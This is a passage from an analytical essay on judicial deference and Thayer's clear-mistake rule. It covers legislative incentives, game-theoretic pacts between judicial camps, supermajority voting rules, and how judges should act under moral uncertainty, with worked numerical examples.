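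The choice of rule also depends heavily on the burden of proof. Siegel requires only a reasonable basis for expecting judicial review to do more good than harm, which is easier to supply for free speech than for technical disputes about the division of powers. If Vermeule insists on measured results instead, no defender of review can meet the burden, but neither can he, because he has no measurements of the costs his rule would save or of how legislatures would behave without the courts.

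## Allowing for what legislatures and other judges will do

The example of 1,000 statutes left out how the courts' rule might affect what Congress passes, but Thayer thought that legislators would respond to the rule. He argued that legislators will leave constitutional questions to the courts if courts police the constitution closely, and that deference would make legislators take those questions seriously. Justice Stephen Breyer made a similar argument a century later. The New Republic's *Modest Proposal* quotes his concern that judges who are too ready to correct legislative errors may keep the people from learning by correcting those errors themselves.

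Law & Liberty's *James Bradley Thayer and Judicial Restraint* objects that the American founders wanted judicial review because they did not trust Congress to judge impartially how far its own powers extend. People who held that view would hardly have expected Congress to become more careful once courts stopped checking its laws.

Both effects are plausible. Suppose a senator thinks the ban on true reports about insolvent banks probably violates the First Amendment, but his voters want it. If he expects the courts to strike it down, he can vote for it, take the credit and let the judges take the blame. If he expects them to uphold it, his vote may send journalists to jail, which gives him a reason to think harder. But that reason will only influence him if he or his voters care about journalists. Thayer's effect should therefore be strongest when an invalid law would hurt most voters, and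 weakest when it would hurt a small or unpopular group.

The evidence is mostly single episodes. The Senate committee in the *Holy Trinity* case left a ban on foreign labour too broad because it expected courts to narrow it. When President George W. Bush signed a campaign finance law in 2002, he said parts of it raised serious constitutional concerns and that he expected the courts to resolve them. Both episodes support Thayer's claim that officials pass difficult questions on to judges.

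Other episodes suggest that legislators take more care when courts check them, or less when courts do not. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because the ban had too little to do with interstate commerce. Congress passed the ban again the next year, adding findings about commerce and a requirement that the gun had moved in or affected interstate commerce. Since most guns have crossed a state line at some point, this shows that Congress attended more to the Court's wording than to the limits of federal power. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Court deferred to Louisiana's judgement that segregated railway carriages were reasonable. Southern legislatures then extended segregation to streetcars, parks and much else rather than examining it more carefully, though they might have extended it whatever the Court had said.

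Nobody has good estimates of either effect, but the example shows how large each would have to be to change which rule is better. When the two errors were equally bad, the clear-mistake rule had a loss of 78 and no review had a loss of 100. No review would become the better rule if ending review made legislators careful enough to pass fewer than 78 invalid statutes instead of 100. When a wrongful uphold was only a quarter as bad as a wrongful strike, no review was already better, with a loss of 25 against 33 for the clear-mistake rule. It would lose that advantage if legislators without courts to check them passed more than 132 invalid statutes.

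The choice between the clear-mistake rule and full review is less sensitive to the number of invalid statutes. If both kinds of error are equally bad, full review has a loss of 200 however many statutes are invalid, because the judges misclassify a fifth of both valid and invalid statutes. The loss under the clear-mistake rule reaches 200 only when 310 statutes are invalid. Deference could therefore triple the number of invalid statutes and still do better than full review, if judges are as overconfident as those in the example.

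### One judge among many

Legislators will change their habits only if they expect the courts as a whole to behave differently, and no single judge controls that. In *The Judiciary Is a They, Not an It*, Vermeule (2005) argues that legal theorists overlook this when they show that a method of judging would be good if all judges used it and conclude that each judge should use it. He calls this inference the fallacy of division. For example, the world might be better off if every country disarmed, but it does not follow that one country should disarm alone.

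One of his examples is textualism, which means following a statute's enacted words. Many textualists argue that if judges ignored committee reports and floor speeches, Congress would have to put what it meant into the statute itself. That may be true if nearly all judges ignore them. But if most judges still read the reports, legislators will keep using them to explain and qualify broad statutory language, and a judge who ignores them will misread the legislature's instructions.

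Suppose, using invented figures, that judges get 10 of every 100 disputed cases wrong when they all read committee reports. If they all ignored the reports, Congress would draft more carefully and they would get only 5 wrong. But a judge who ignores the reports alone, while Congress still relies on them, gets 20 wrong. She therefore does better to read the reports as long as other judges do, even though the judiciary would make fewer errors if every judge ignored them. A judge can also go wrong by being the only one to consult the reports. If Congress has put its policy into the text and left the reports to members who lost the vote, those members may mislead her.

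Vermeule doubts that American judges can keep to a common method long enough to change how Congress behaves. They disagree about methods, make mistakes, and retire. The Supreme Court's use of legislative history rose from 1937 until about 1950, fell, rose sharply in the mid-1970s, declined from the mid-1980s, rose in the mid-1990s, and then fell. The Court also can't simply impose a method on other courts. After it struck down federal statutes in 1995 and 2000 for exceeding Congress's power over commerce, lower courts still rejected almost all similar challenges.

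Delay makes coordination harder still. A statute may take years to reach the Supreme Court, so a new rule first applies to statutes that Congress passed before it knew about the rule. By the time statutes drafted under the new rule arrive, the Court may have new members and different doctrines.

A court may even be unable to settle on a method by voting. Vermeule gives the example of three judges who rank three ways of using historical evidence differently, and the same problem can arise with rules of deference. Suppose the first judge prefers full review, then the clear-mistake rule, then the clear-text rule. The second prefers the clear-mistake rule, then the clear-text rule, then full review. The third prefers the clear-text rule, then full review, then the clear-mistake rule. Full review beats the clear-mistake rule, the clear-mistake rule beats the clear-text rule, and the clear-text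 rule beats full review, each by two votes to one. Whichever rule the court adopts, two of the three judges would prefer the same alternative.

### What a lone deferential judge achieves

Vermeule's objection applies to only some reasons for deference. If a judge defers because she distrusts her own reading of the constitution, her reason holds whatever her colleagues do. But if she defers to make legislators more careful, she needs her colleagues to join her, because Congress will not change its habits in response to one justice out of nine.

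Felix Frankfurter was sometimes close to this position. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), he would have let a state require schoolchildren to salute the flag, but the Court ruled against the state six to three. Legislators watching the case had no reason to think the Court would leave such questions to them.

A lone judge can still affect results when the vote is close. Suppose nine judges vote independently, and each votes to strike down 70 percent of invalid statutes and 30 percent of valid ones. If five votes are enough to strike a statute down, the court strikes down about 90 percent of invalid statutes and 9.9 percent of valid ones. If one judge always votes to uphold, those figures fall to about 81 percent and 5.8 percent. If one statute in ten is invalid, her deference does more good than harm unless wrongly upholding a statute is nearly four times as bad as wrongly striking one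 down.

She might also hope that her example will eventually persuade the others. Vermeule replies that when an ideal is out of reach, getting as close as possible may be worse than giving it up. Lone deference might therefore do harm, but in the calculation just given it often helps.

Vermeule also describes the opposite mistake, the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what is good for one judge must be good for all. A court of nine Thayerians might uphold invalid statutes that a mixed court would strike down, while a court with no Thayerians might strike down too many valid ones. If a mixture is best, he thinks the presidents who nominate judges and the senators who confirm them are responsible for creating it, since judges can't change their convictions to balance a court.

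The nine-judge calculation assumes the judges' mistakes have no political slant. If conservative judges defer to liberal legislatures while liberal judges strike down conservative laws, or the other way round, the restraint of one camp leaves its own side worse off. A judge may then have a reason to stop deferring even if she thinks everyone should defer.

### Deference as a pact

Sunstein suggests that Thayer's rule may work only as a pact between left-of-centre and right-of-centre judges, like an arms-control agreement. Without a strong norm, both camps will be tempted to break it, and he thinks this has happened. San Francisco Attorney's *Supreme Court Watch* (2018) likewise calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which neither side will disarm first.

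Suppose each camp gains 2 when it strikes down laws it dislikes and loses 3 when the other camp strikes down laws it values. If both defer, each gets 0.

| | Right camp defers | Right camp strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Left camp defers | Left 0, right 0 | Left −3, right +2 |
| Left camp strikes | Left +2, right −3 | Left −1, right −1 |

The left camp does better by striking whether the right camp defers or strikes. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the right defers, and loses 1 instead of 3 if the right strikes. The same is true for the right camp, so both strike and each ends up with −1, when each could have had 0 if both had deferred.

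The dilemma exists only because each camp loses more when the other strikes down laws than it gains when it does so itself. A judge who believes that the other camp's laws violate fundamental rights might put her gain from striking them down at 4 and her loss from the other camp's strikes at 3. She would then prefer a court on which everyone strikes down laws to one on which everyone defers, so she would have no reason to want the pact. Fallon's view that wrongly upholding a law is the worse error gives some support to this weighting.

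### What repeated dealings can change

Judges face each other year after year, so a camp that breaks the pact can expect retaliation. Suppose each camp defers until the other strikes, and from then on always strikes. Let d be the weight a camp gives to each year compared with the year before it. Breaking the pact gains 2 now and costs 1 in every later year, and those later losses add up to d/(1 − d). Keeping the pact is at least as good if

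d/(1 − d) ≥ 2

which means that d must be at least two-thirds. In general, d must be at least the gain from striking divided by the loss from being struck at. Judges with long careers should usually meet this condition, so repeated dealings seem to make deference fairly easy to sustain.

The table does not account for majority voting. Four justices cannot strike down a statute without a fifth, so the other five gain little from the four's promise to defer. The majority's only selfish reason to hold back is that it may one day be in the minority. If each camp controls the court for ten years at a time, the majority gains 2 a year for ten years before it starts losing 3 a year. It will keep the pact only if 3d¹⁰ is at least 2, which requires d to be at least about 0.96 instead of 0.67. A camp that expects to keep control for several decades has even less reason to hold back.

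History fits this pattern fairly well. As Starting Points recounts, Thayer's idea first appealed to progressives whose laws faced conservative judges. The right took it up after the Supreme Court under Earl Warren, chief justice from 1953 to 1969, began to advance liberal causes. Restraint has tended to attract whichever side was losing in court. In *Judicial Self-Restraint*, Epstein and Landes (2012) tested whether left-leaning justices tend to invalidate conservative laws and right-leaning justices liberal ones. They cite earlier work by Frank Cross, who found that most justices since 1953 took an ideological approach to judicial review.

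It is also doubtful that a pact on Thayer's terms ever existed. Sanders (2026), in *Reasonable Doubt About James Bradley Thayer*, argues that courts rarely used the reasonable-doubt standard in the years before Thayer's essay. However, a narrower truce has lasted since the late 1930s. Justices of both camps have almost always upheld ordinary economic regulation against claims that it deprives people of liberty without due process. Judges may find a pact about working hours or licensing rules easier to keep than one about abortion or guns, because they have less to gain by breaking it.

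Retaliation works best when everyone can tell who broke the agreement. Under Thayer's rule, a judge who strikes down a statute can say that the mistake was clear, but her opponents may sincerely disagree and retaliate against a decision that complied with the agreement. Vermeule describes a similar problem with precedent, in which one generation of judges casually overrules earlier decisions and the next believes in respecting precedent. If the later judges respect the new rulings, only judges who do not respect precedent will change the law, and the changes will accumulate in the direction those judges favour. If the later judges overrule the new rulings, they behave like the judges they criticise. A deferential judge who inherits an aggressive ruling against a statute faces the same choice, and believing in restraint does not tell her which option to take.

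### Requiring more votes

Sunstein also thinks individual judges find it extremely hard to keep to Thayer's rule, because the temptation to deviate is too strong. A court could instead require a supermajority to strike down a statute. Each judge would then vote for the reading she thinks best, and the supermajority requirement would provide the deference.

Gersen and Vermeule (2007), in *Chevron as a Voting Rule*, develop this idea for government agencies. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Gersen and Vermeule proposed that individual judges should stop deferring, and that the agency should instead win unless a supermajority, say six of the nine justices, thought it was wrong. They mention Thayerian deference as another doctrine that a voting rule could replace. Nebraska's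 constitution already requires five of the state supreme court's seven judges to agree before the court can hold a statute unconstitutional, and North Dakota's requires four of five.

Their main argument for a voting rule is that it is easier to say which of two readings is better than whether the worse one is still reasonable. A judge who thinks a challenger's reading is 65 percent likely to be correct has no obvious way to decide whether that makes the agency clearly wrong, and under a voting rule she does not have to. The rule also leaves less room for bias, because a judge who wants to uphold a measure can no longer admit that it is probably unlawful but call it reasonable. If the rule produces too little deference, the court can require seven votes instead of six, which is a more definite change than replacing "unreasonable" with "clearly unreasonable".

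The same example of nine independent judges shows how much the number of votes matters. Each judge again finds a statute invalid 70 percent of the time when it is invalid and 30 percent of the time when it is valid.

| Votes needed to strike | Invalid statutes struck down | Valid statutes struck down | Total loss per 1,000 statutes, 100 invalid, errors equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 90% | 9.9% | 99 |
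| Six | 73% | 2.5% | 50 |
| Seven | 46% | 0.4% | 58 |
| Eight | 20% | 0.04% | 81 |

Requiring seven votes instead of five to strike down a statute nearly eliminates wrongful strikes, but it also lets more than half of the invalid statutes stand. If the two errors are equally bad, six votes is the best requirement. Seven is best if wrongly striking down a statute is about 1.4 to 7.7 times as bad as wrongly upholding one. Five is best if wrongly upholding a statute is more than about 3.9 times as bad as wrongly striking one down.

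Like calculations based on the jury theorem, these figures depend heavily on the judges voting independently. Suppose that on half of all questions the judges follow a common cue, which is right 70 percent of the time. Requiring seven votes instead of five then reduces wrongful strikes only from about 20 to 15 percent, while correct strikes fall from about 80 to 58 percent. The higher threshold protects valid statutes much less than it would if the judges voted independently, because judges who share a mistake reach seven votes as easily as five.

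There is evidence that judges influence one another. Federal appeals courts assign judges to panels of three at random, and *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman 2003) treats this as a natural experiment on the effect of ideology. Gersen and Vermeule report that in cases about agencies, a judge who sits with two colleagues from the other party tends to vote more like them. Gersen and Vermeule expect this tendency to weaken if a panel must be unanimous to rule against an agency, because a single judge could then decide the case for the agency and would have less reason to go along with the others.

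A supermajority rule can also achieve part of what Sunstein's pact would, without requiring trust. If a court is divided five to four, a six-vote rule prevents either camp from striking down a statute alone. If it is divided six to three, as the Supreme Court has been since 2020, the rule must require seven votes. Whether a given threshold works therefore depends on the size of the larger camp, which a single appointment can change.

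### Which statutes a voting rule protects

Matthew Stephenson, in *The Costs of Voting Rule Chevron*, replies that a voting rule and a doctrine of deference protect different measures, even if they protect the same number. In his example, the voting rule is that an agency loses only if all three judges on a panel vote against it. If two judges think the agency is obviously wrong and the third thinks it is right, the agency loses under the doctrine but wins under the voting rule. If all three think the agency is probably wrong but the question is close, it wins under the doctrine but loses under the voting rule.

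The same happens with statutes. Suppose that all nine justices think the ban on true reports about banks is probably unconstitutional, but each admits that a reasonable legislator could disagree. They would uphold the ban under Thayer's rule but strike it down under a seven-vote rule. The results are reversed if six justices think the ban is plainly unconstitutional and three think it valid.

Gersen and Vermeule acknowledged this difference but thought it was either neutral or an improvement, since deference would shift to the questions that most divide judges. Stephenson replied that an agency's expertise is a good reason to defer when a question is close, but not when most judges think the agency has plainly disobeyed Congress. His objection is even stronger against using the rule to implement Thayer's standard, which is meant to protect statutes in close cases. The objection is weaker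 if the rule is meant to correct for unreliable judges, since agreement among judges may be evidence that the answer is clear.

Stephenson also questions whether the voting rule would make a judge's task easier. A referee for a scientific journal may find it easier to say that a study's conclusions are plausible than that they are correct, and a judge may likewise see quickly that a question has good arguments on both sides. Under the doctrine she can stop there, but under the voting rule she must decide which side is right. He adds that a voting rule allows few degrees of deference, since a panel of three can require only two votes or three, and that a trial judge sitting alone cannot use it.

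The rule can also produce odd results if judges vote in unexpected ways. If all nine are undecided and vote at random, seven or more will vote to strike down a statute about 9 percent of the time, whereas under Thayer's rule they would all uphold it. Some judges may also continue to defer individually, which Gersen and Vermeule call "double deference". They think this is unlikely, but if three of the nine never find a mistake clear enough to strike down a statute, the court can never reach the seven votes it needs to do so.

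Five justices who want to strike down a law might also get around a supermajority requirement. Gersen and Vermeule discuss a majority that fails to get enough votes against an agency's reading of a statute, then rejects the agency's action on another ground that needs only five votes. In a constitutional case, five justices could read the banking law as covering only false reports, which would defeat its purpose without deciding whether it is valid. A court would have to apply the supermajority rule to such readings too, or accept that the rule constrains judges less than it appears to.

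Gersen and Vermeule believe that the Supreme Court could adopt their rule for agency cases itself, with fewer legal obstacles than in constitutional cases. But a majority that can adopt a voting rule can also abandon it, so a rule the justices made for themselves would be vulnerable to the same temptation as Sunstein's pact. Nebraska and North Dakota avoid this problem by putting their voting rules in their constitutions. Congress could try to impose such a rule on the Supreme Court by ordinary statute, but five justices might strike that statute down as unconstitutional.

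## When judges doubt their own moral judgement

A supermajority rule sets how many votes a court needs, but each judge still has to decide how to vote. Under open-ended clauses such as equal protection, her vote often depends on a moral question, and she may be unsure of the answer even if she knows the facts and the law well. Whether she should then defer to the legislature, as many people would say, depends on what she is unsure about.

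### Three kinds of doubt

The judge in the banking case may be unsure of the facts, such as whether true reports about insolvent banks cause runs that would not otherwise have happened. She may know the facts but be unsure which moral or legal theory is right, such as whether a government may ever punish people for telling the truth. Or she may doubt herself. If she once worked for a newspaper, she may suspect that she would side with the journalist whatever the arguments were.

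In the threshold formula, doubt about the facts affects only p, the probability that the statute is unconstitutional. Doubt about theories can also affect the losses, because theories disagree about how bad each error is. A judge's doubt about herself affects how much her view of the existing arguments is worth, but gives her no new argument for or against the ban.

The legal scholar Courtney Cox (2023) argues in *The Uncertain Judge* that a judge can know all the relevant facts, laws and theories of judging and still not know what she ought to do. Philosophers call such doubt about theories normative uncertainty. Judges seldom admit to it, but some show signs of it. Antonin Scalia wrote that he might prove a "faint-hearted originalist" because he could not imagine upholding a statute that imposed flogging. Cox takes this as evidence that he was not certain of pure originalism. In *Dobbs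 v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, Chief Justice John Roberts complained that both the majority and the dissent showed "a relentless freedom from doubt on the legal issue that I cannot share".

### Following the likeliest theory

Cox argues that it is a mistake for a judge with such doubts to simply follow the theory she thinks most likely to be correct. Suppose she is 90 percent sure of a theory that allows her either to reverse a lower court's decision or to send the case back, and gives the other 10 percent to a theory on which reversing is wrong. The likelier theory permits her to reverse, but she would then accept a 10 percent chance of error and gain nothing, because sending the case back is acceptable under both theories.

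Following the likeliest moral theory can also lead a judge to do what she thinks is probably wrong. If she gives 45 percent credence to a theory that favours upholding a statute, and 30 and 25 percent to two theories that favour striking it down, she would uphold the statute despite thinking there is a 55 percent chance that doing so is a mistake.

Cox's most important objection is that theories disagree about the stakes. A judge may be 90 percent sure of a theory on which striking down a statute would be slightly wrong, and give a 10 percent chance to another on which upholding it would be a grave injustice. She might still uphold it, but she should at least consider the possible injustice. Sepielli (2010), in *'Along an imperfectly-lighted path'*, makes the same objection about moral choices in general and recommends choosing the action with the highest expected value.

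A critic might reply that a judge ought to do what she believes is right, and that the law already has doctrines for doubtful cases, such as deferring to Congress. Cox answers that if believing a decision to be right made it right, a judge who sincerely upheld segregation would have made no mistake. She adds that deferring to Congress "is itself a decision", and that theories differ about when a judge should do it. This is a problem for anyone who sees Thayer's rule as the neutral choice for an undecided judge, because she may also be unsure whether to follow the rule.

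It is also puzzling how caution could be a legal duty. If the law made it wrong to choose any option that might be wrong when a safe one was available, a judge who thought reversing was probably permissible would have to conclude that it was definitely not. Cox avoids this contradiction by separating what a judge ought to do as a judge from what it is rational for her to do given her doubts, so reversing may well be legally correct and still be an unnecessary risk.

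### Expected rightness and *Brown*

To show what a better method might look like, Cox adapts one from the philosopher Ted Lockhart. The judge scores how right each decision would be on each theory, multiplies each score by her credence in the theory (how likely she thinks it is to be correct), and adds up the results. If her credences are p₁ to pₙ and the scores for a decision are j₁ to jₙ, then

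expected rightness = p₁j₁ + p₂j₂ + … + pₙjₙ

She chooses the decision with the highest total. Cox offers this as an illustration and expressly declines to defend it.

Her main example is *Brown*, in which the justices had to decide whether to abandon the "separate but equal" doctrine that the Court had accepted in *Plessy*. She imagines two judges, Hector and Diomedes, who consider three simplified theories. Under common law constitutionalism, constitutional law develops through precedent, and courts may abandon a rule that has proved unworkable or unjust. Under originalism, courts keep a precedent unless it conflicts with the original understanding of the text. Under natural law, they must abandon a precedent that is seriously immoral. Hector and Diomedes agree on the scores but disagree about which theory is most likely to be correct.

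| Theory | Score for abandoning *Plessy* | Score for following *Plessy* | Hector's credence | Diomedes's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common law constitutionalism | 8 | 2 | 70% | 20% |
| Originalism | 3 | 6 | 10% | 70% |
| Natural law | 10 | 0 | 20% | 10% |

For Hector, abandoning *Plessy* has an expected rightness of 7.9 and following it has 2. He would have reached the same result by following his favourite theory. Diomedes is an originalist and thinks originalism favours *Plessy*, but his expected rightness is 4.7 for abandoning it and 4.6 for following it. He therefore votes to end segregation without changing his mind about what originalism requires or how likely it is to be correct. Cox suggests that such reasoning could help explain how justices with different theories reached a unanimous decision, though she does not claim that they made these calculations.

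A small change in Diomedes's scores would reverse his decision. Cox notes that if he scored following *Plessy* at 7 instead of 6 under originalism, that option's total would rise to 5.3 and he would vote to keep segregation. Her example also depends on a disputed reading of history, since some originalists argue that the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment supports *Brown*.

The example does answer Vermeule's point that a judge in 1954 could not have known whether she was writing a *Brown* or another *Dred Scott*. On Cox's approach she would not need to know, because she could act on how likely each theory was and how much was at stake. The method helps a judge act consistently on her moral beliefs, but it cannot correct them. A justice in 1857 who thought that a ban on slavery in the territories gravely wronged slaveholders could have used it to reach the decision in *Dred Scott*.

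### Comparing the stakes

A more basic difficulty is that the theories themselves provide no common unit for the scores. A judge can often tell how two decisions compare within one theory. For example, she can say that on a natural law view, ending segregation slowly is worse than ending it at once, but much better than keeping it. To calculate expected rightness, however, she must also compare the size of a mistake on one theory with the size of a mistake on another.

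Diomedes could double both of his originalist scores, to 6 and 12, without changing how originalism ranks the two decisions or the ratio between its scores. But following *Plessy* would then win by 8.8 to 6.8. To rule out the doubling, he needs a reason to think that three points under originalism matter half as much as six points under common law constitutionalism.

Cox mentions further obstacles. Some theories of duty classify an act as either wrong or not wrong, without degrees. And if one theory has a much wider range of scores than another, it may determine the result in nearly every case, but rescaling both to the same range would misrepresent how much is at stake under the first. A judge who gave 1 percent credence to a theory on which wrongly striking down any statute was a catastrophe might never strike one down. If the theory instead treated wrongly upholding a statute as a catastrophe,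 she would strike down almost every statute.

Cox thinks the most promising proposal is by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. They would use expected value where theories share a scale, and otherwise treat each theory's ranking of the options as a kind of weighted vote. But a court often has only two options, to strike the statute down or uphold it. The vote then goes to the option favoured by theories that together have more than half of the judge's credence. Diomedes would follow *Plessy* by 70 percent to 30, so the vote would not produce the result that Cox counts as a success.

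Felipe Jiménez, who reviewed Cox's article for Jotwell, suggests that institutions might help where calculation does not. He thinks the United States is especially prone to this kind of doubt because it chooses judges partly for their politics, does not train them centrally, and pays great attention to their individual styles. A more uniform judiciary would have fewer theories to choose between, but its judges might also be more likely to all make the same mistake.

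### Moral doubt as a reason to intervene

If a judge can compare the stakes at least roughly, moral doubt does not always favour the legislature. Suppose the judge in the banking case is 70 percent confident in a theory that allows the government to punish true statements that do serious economic harm. Under this theory, the ban is valid and striking it down would be a moral loss of 1. She is 30 percent confident in a theory that never allows the government to punish true statements about public matters. Under that theory, the ban is invalid and upholding it would be a moral loss of 5.

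The expected loss from upholding the ban is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5. The expected loss from striking it down is 0.7 × 1, or 0.7. She should therefore strike down a statute that she thinks is probably valid. The threshold formula gives the same answer, because with these losses the threshold is one in six, or about 17 percent.

A judge who started out certain of the first theory would uphold the ban, but would favour striking it down once her credence in the second theory passed 17 percent. A judge who started out certain of the second theory would vote to uphold only if her credence in it fell below 17 percent. The first judge would therefore intervene after a much smaller loss of confidence than the second would need to defer. If wrongly striking down the ban were five times as bad as wrongly upholding it, the threshold would be about 83 percent and the effect would be reversed.

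The judge also has to write an opinion. In *Super-Dicta*, Cox (2025) argues that a judge who responds rationally to her own doubts usually cannot state her real reasons. If this judge wrote that the ban was probably valid but that wrongly upholding it would be worse than wrongly striking it down, the law would depend on how sure one judge felt on one day. Such an opinion would probably be unacceptable under every theory she takes seriously. She would instead have to write that the First Amendment forbids the government to punish the truth, a claim she thinks is 70 percent likely to be false.

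Later courts would apply that reasoning to other statutes, so the opinion could do more harm than the ruling. If this raises the loss from wrongly striking down the ban from 1 to 3, the expected loss from striking it down becomes 2.1, and the judge should uphold it after all. A judge who follows Thayer has an easier task because she can write that a reasonable legislator could think the ban valid. That is a claim about the arguments, not about her own state of mind. Cox distinguishes legal rules for hard cases from a judge's private response to doubt, and takes no position on whether courts should adopt such rules.

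Charles Barzun and Michael Gilbert have proposed a rule of that kind that does not favour the legislature. Courts would decide hard constitutional cases against whichever side could more easily have avoided the conflict. In the banking case, that might be the journalist, who could have waited for the examiners to finish, or Congress, which could have banned only false reports. Nelson and Schwartzman (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions in Rights Conflicts*, criticise this approach and argue that hard cases have benefits, including what people learn from them. Deference also sacrifices this benefit, because a judge who upholds a statute as soon as she sees that the moral question is hard will add little to anyone's understanding of it.

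### Doubt about oneself

Philosophers use the term higher-order evidence for information about how well a person has judged her other evidence. In a standard example, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, then learns that she may have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the pilot noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* discusses whether such cases involve incompatible norms, one requiring her to believe her conclusion and the other requiring her to suspend judgement. González de Prado, in *Dispossessing Defeat*, argues that caution can be rational even if the warning is misleading and her original reasoning was sound.

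There is a strong case for treating moral judgement the same way. It is as fallible as other kinds of judgement, and people who are morally mistaken usually feel no different from people who are right. Seven justices in *Plessy* saw nothing unreasonable about segregated railway carriages. A judge who learns that people with her background often get a certain kind of moral question wrong cannot dismiss this evidence by consulting her conscience again, because the evidence gives her reason to doubt her conscience.

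The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes one approach in which people treat themselves like measuring instruments and match their confidence to their expected reliability. If the judge is 75 percent sure that the ban is invalid, but judges like her are right only 55 percent of the time when they feel that sure, she should lower her confidence to 55 percent.

This still does not require her to defer. The pilot can land somewhere closer, but the judge has no equally safe option, because upholding the ban may send a journalist to jail for exercising a constitutional right. If she is 55 percent confident that the ban is unconstitutional, she should still strike it down, provided the two errors are equally bad and striking it down has no other drawback. Even if she gave her moral judgement no weight and went back to even odds, the losses in the last example would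 lead her to strike it down. Her self-doubt supports deference only if she has a reason to trust the legislature's judgement more than her own.

Many philosophers doubt that anyone should defer on moral questions. A driver can reasonably believe that her brakes are failing just because a mechanic told her. But something seems wrong with a person who believes that eating meat is immoral only because an expert told her so, even if the expert is right. She does not understand why it is immoral and may not know what to think about a slightly different case. Robert Paul Wolff, a philosopher best known for defending anarchism, held that autonomous people must act on their own reasoning.

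These objections have less force against a judge than against a private citizen. A judge can treat disagreement as evidence about her own reliability and still think the question through. Waldron (2009) points out in *Judges as moral reasoners* that judges and legislators decide in the name of a whole society, including people who start from different moral premises, so the ideal of thinking for oneself may not suit their role. Thayer's rule also requires deference only in action, so a judge can uphold a statute while still believing it is unjust.

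### When the legislature's view is better evidence

A judge's doubt about her own moral judgement supports deference only if the legislature is more reliable than she is on the kind of moral question the case presents. Suppose again that a statute is initially as likely to be valid as invalid, the legislature passes it, and the judge independently finds it invalid. If the judge is right 70 percent of the time on such questions and the legislature 60 percent, the chance that the statute is invalid is about 61 percent. If she discovers that she is right only 55 percent of the time, the chance falls to 45 percent, and she should uphold the statute if upholding an invalid statute is as bad as striking down a valid one. But if the legislature is right only 50 percent of the time, the chance is 55 percent and she should strike it down.

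Ronald Dworkin argued that judicial review ensures that a society debates its most fundamental moral questions as matters of principle. Waldron suspects that scholars think judges are good at moral reasoning because judicial opinions sound like philosophy seminars, whereas legislatures sound chaotic. He argues that judges' duty to apply the law can make their moral reasoning worse, because a precedent or statute may prevent them from using the most relevant argument. In *Rights and moral reasoning*, Sadurski (2009) challenges what he sees as both sides' assumption that interpreting constitutional rights correctly takes a special moral capacity. If he is right, a judge's doubts about her moral ability matter less than those about her legal skill.

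If courts are no better than legislatures at protecting rights, as Waldron maintains in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, neither judges nor legislators can claim superior insight. Which of them judges better may also depend on the subject. Legislators who hear from frightened depositors may be better than judges at weighing speech against the danger of a bank run, but worse at deciding what a society owes to an unpopular minority.

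The legislature's errors must also come from different sources from the judge's. If a judge suspects that her years at a newspaper have made her overvalue free speech, the view of legislators with other backgrounds is a useful check. It is much less useful if she suspects herself of a prejudice that most legislators share. Cox notes that some members of the *Brown* Court may have sympathised with segregationists. If such a justice had been inclined to uphold segregation, the agreement of Southern legislatures would have been poor evidence that he was right.

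A prejudice that a judge shares with the legislature can even be a reason for her to trust herself when they disagree. Suppose a prejudiced judge recognises only 40 percent of the unjust laws that burden a minority, but wrongly condemns only 5 percent of the just ones. If such laws are equally likely to be just or unjust, a law she condemns is about 89 percent likely to be unjust. Her prejudice inclines her to uphold these laws, so she condemns few of them and is usually right when she does.

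Finally, the legislature's decision has to be evidence about the merits. Tushnet (2026), in *First-, Second-, and Third-Order Reasons in Legal Institutions, with First Amendment Examples*, observes that courts need second-order reasons because they usually review what someone else has already decided. That earlier decision may not have addressed the moral question. If Congress held hearings on the banking bill and voted down an exemption for true statements, its decision is evidence that many people considered the journalist's claim and found it unpersuasive, but if the clause was buried in a spending bill, its passage provides very little evidence about the merits.

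Legislators' interests complicate the case for deferring to their moral judgement. The philosopher Joseph Raz suspects that legislators are often too attached to sectional interests to try to establish what rights people have. But as Waldron notes, Raz also accepts that people sometimes cannot appreciate the plight of a group unless they belong to it. A legislature that includes members of the affected group may therefore know something the court does not. Waldron adds that good decisions might even emerge from bargaining among legislators who are not thinking about the moral question. That is possible, but a judge would need some evidence that it had happened before treating a bargain as moral testimony.

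### The right to decide

A judge may also defer because she thinks, as Waldron does, that the legislature has the right to decide, whether or not it is likely to be correct. Such a judge should uphold even some statutes that she is sure are unjust, just as a citizen may accept an election result even when she is sure the worse candidate won. By contrast, a judge who defers only because the legislature is more likely to be right should stop when she learns that it was careless or prejudiced, and has no reason to defer if she is confident that her own judgement is better.

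However, she may doubt whether the legislature has this right, because a constitution that limits Congress may have given courts the power to enforce the limits. This too is doubt about which theory is correct, so she can include it in the calculation. Suppose she lowers her credence in the theory on which the ban is valid from 70 to 50 percent, and gives those 20 points to the view that striking it down would wrong the citizens whose representatives passed it. The expected loss from upholding the ban is still 1.5. If the loss from overriding the citizens is c, the expected loss from striking the ban down is 0.5 + 0.2c. She should therefore uphold the ban only if c is more than 5, which would mean she thinks overriding a democratic decision is worse than jailing someone for telling the truth.

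If she gives Waldron's view a 40 percent chance of being right and the first theory 30 percent, c only needs to be greater than 3. But she has less reason to apply his view to some statutes than to others. His argument assumes that democratic institutions work reasonably well and that most people are committed to rights, so it gives her little reason to uphold a law that takes the vote away from some of the citizens the legislature claims to act for.

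## Deciding when a mistake is clear

A judge may adopt Thayer's rule because she doubts her own judgement or because she thinks the legislature has the right to decide. Either way, she must work out whether the legislature has made a clear mistake, and she needs a theory of interpretation to do that, as Michael Smith noted in *Thayerian Deference and Constitutional Interpretation*. Scholars who offer deference as an alternative to originalism therefore give her no way to start judging whether a mistake is clear.

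### Clear under which theory

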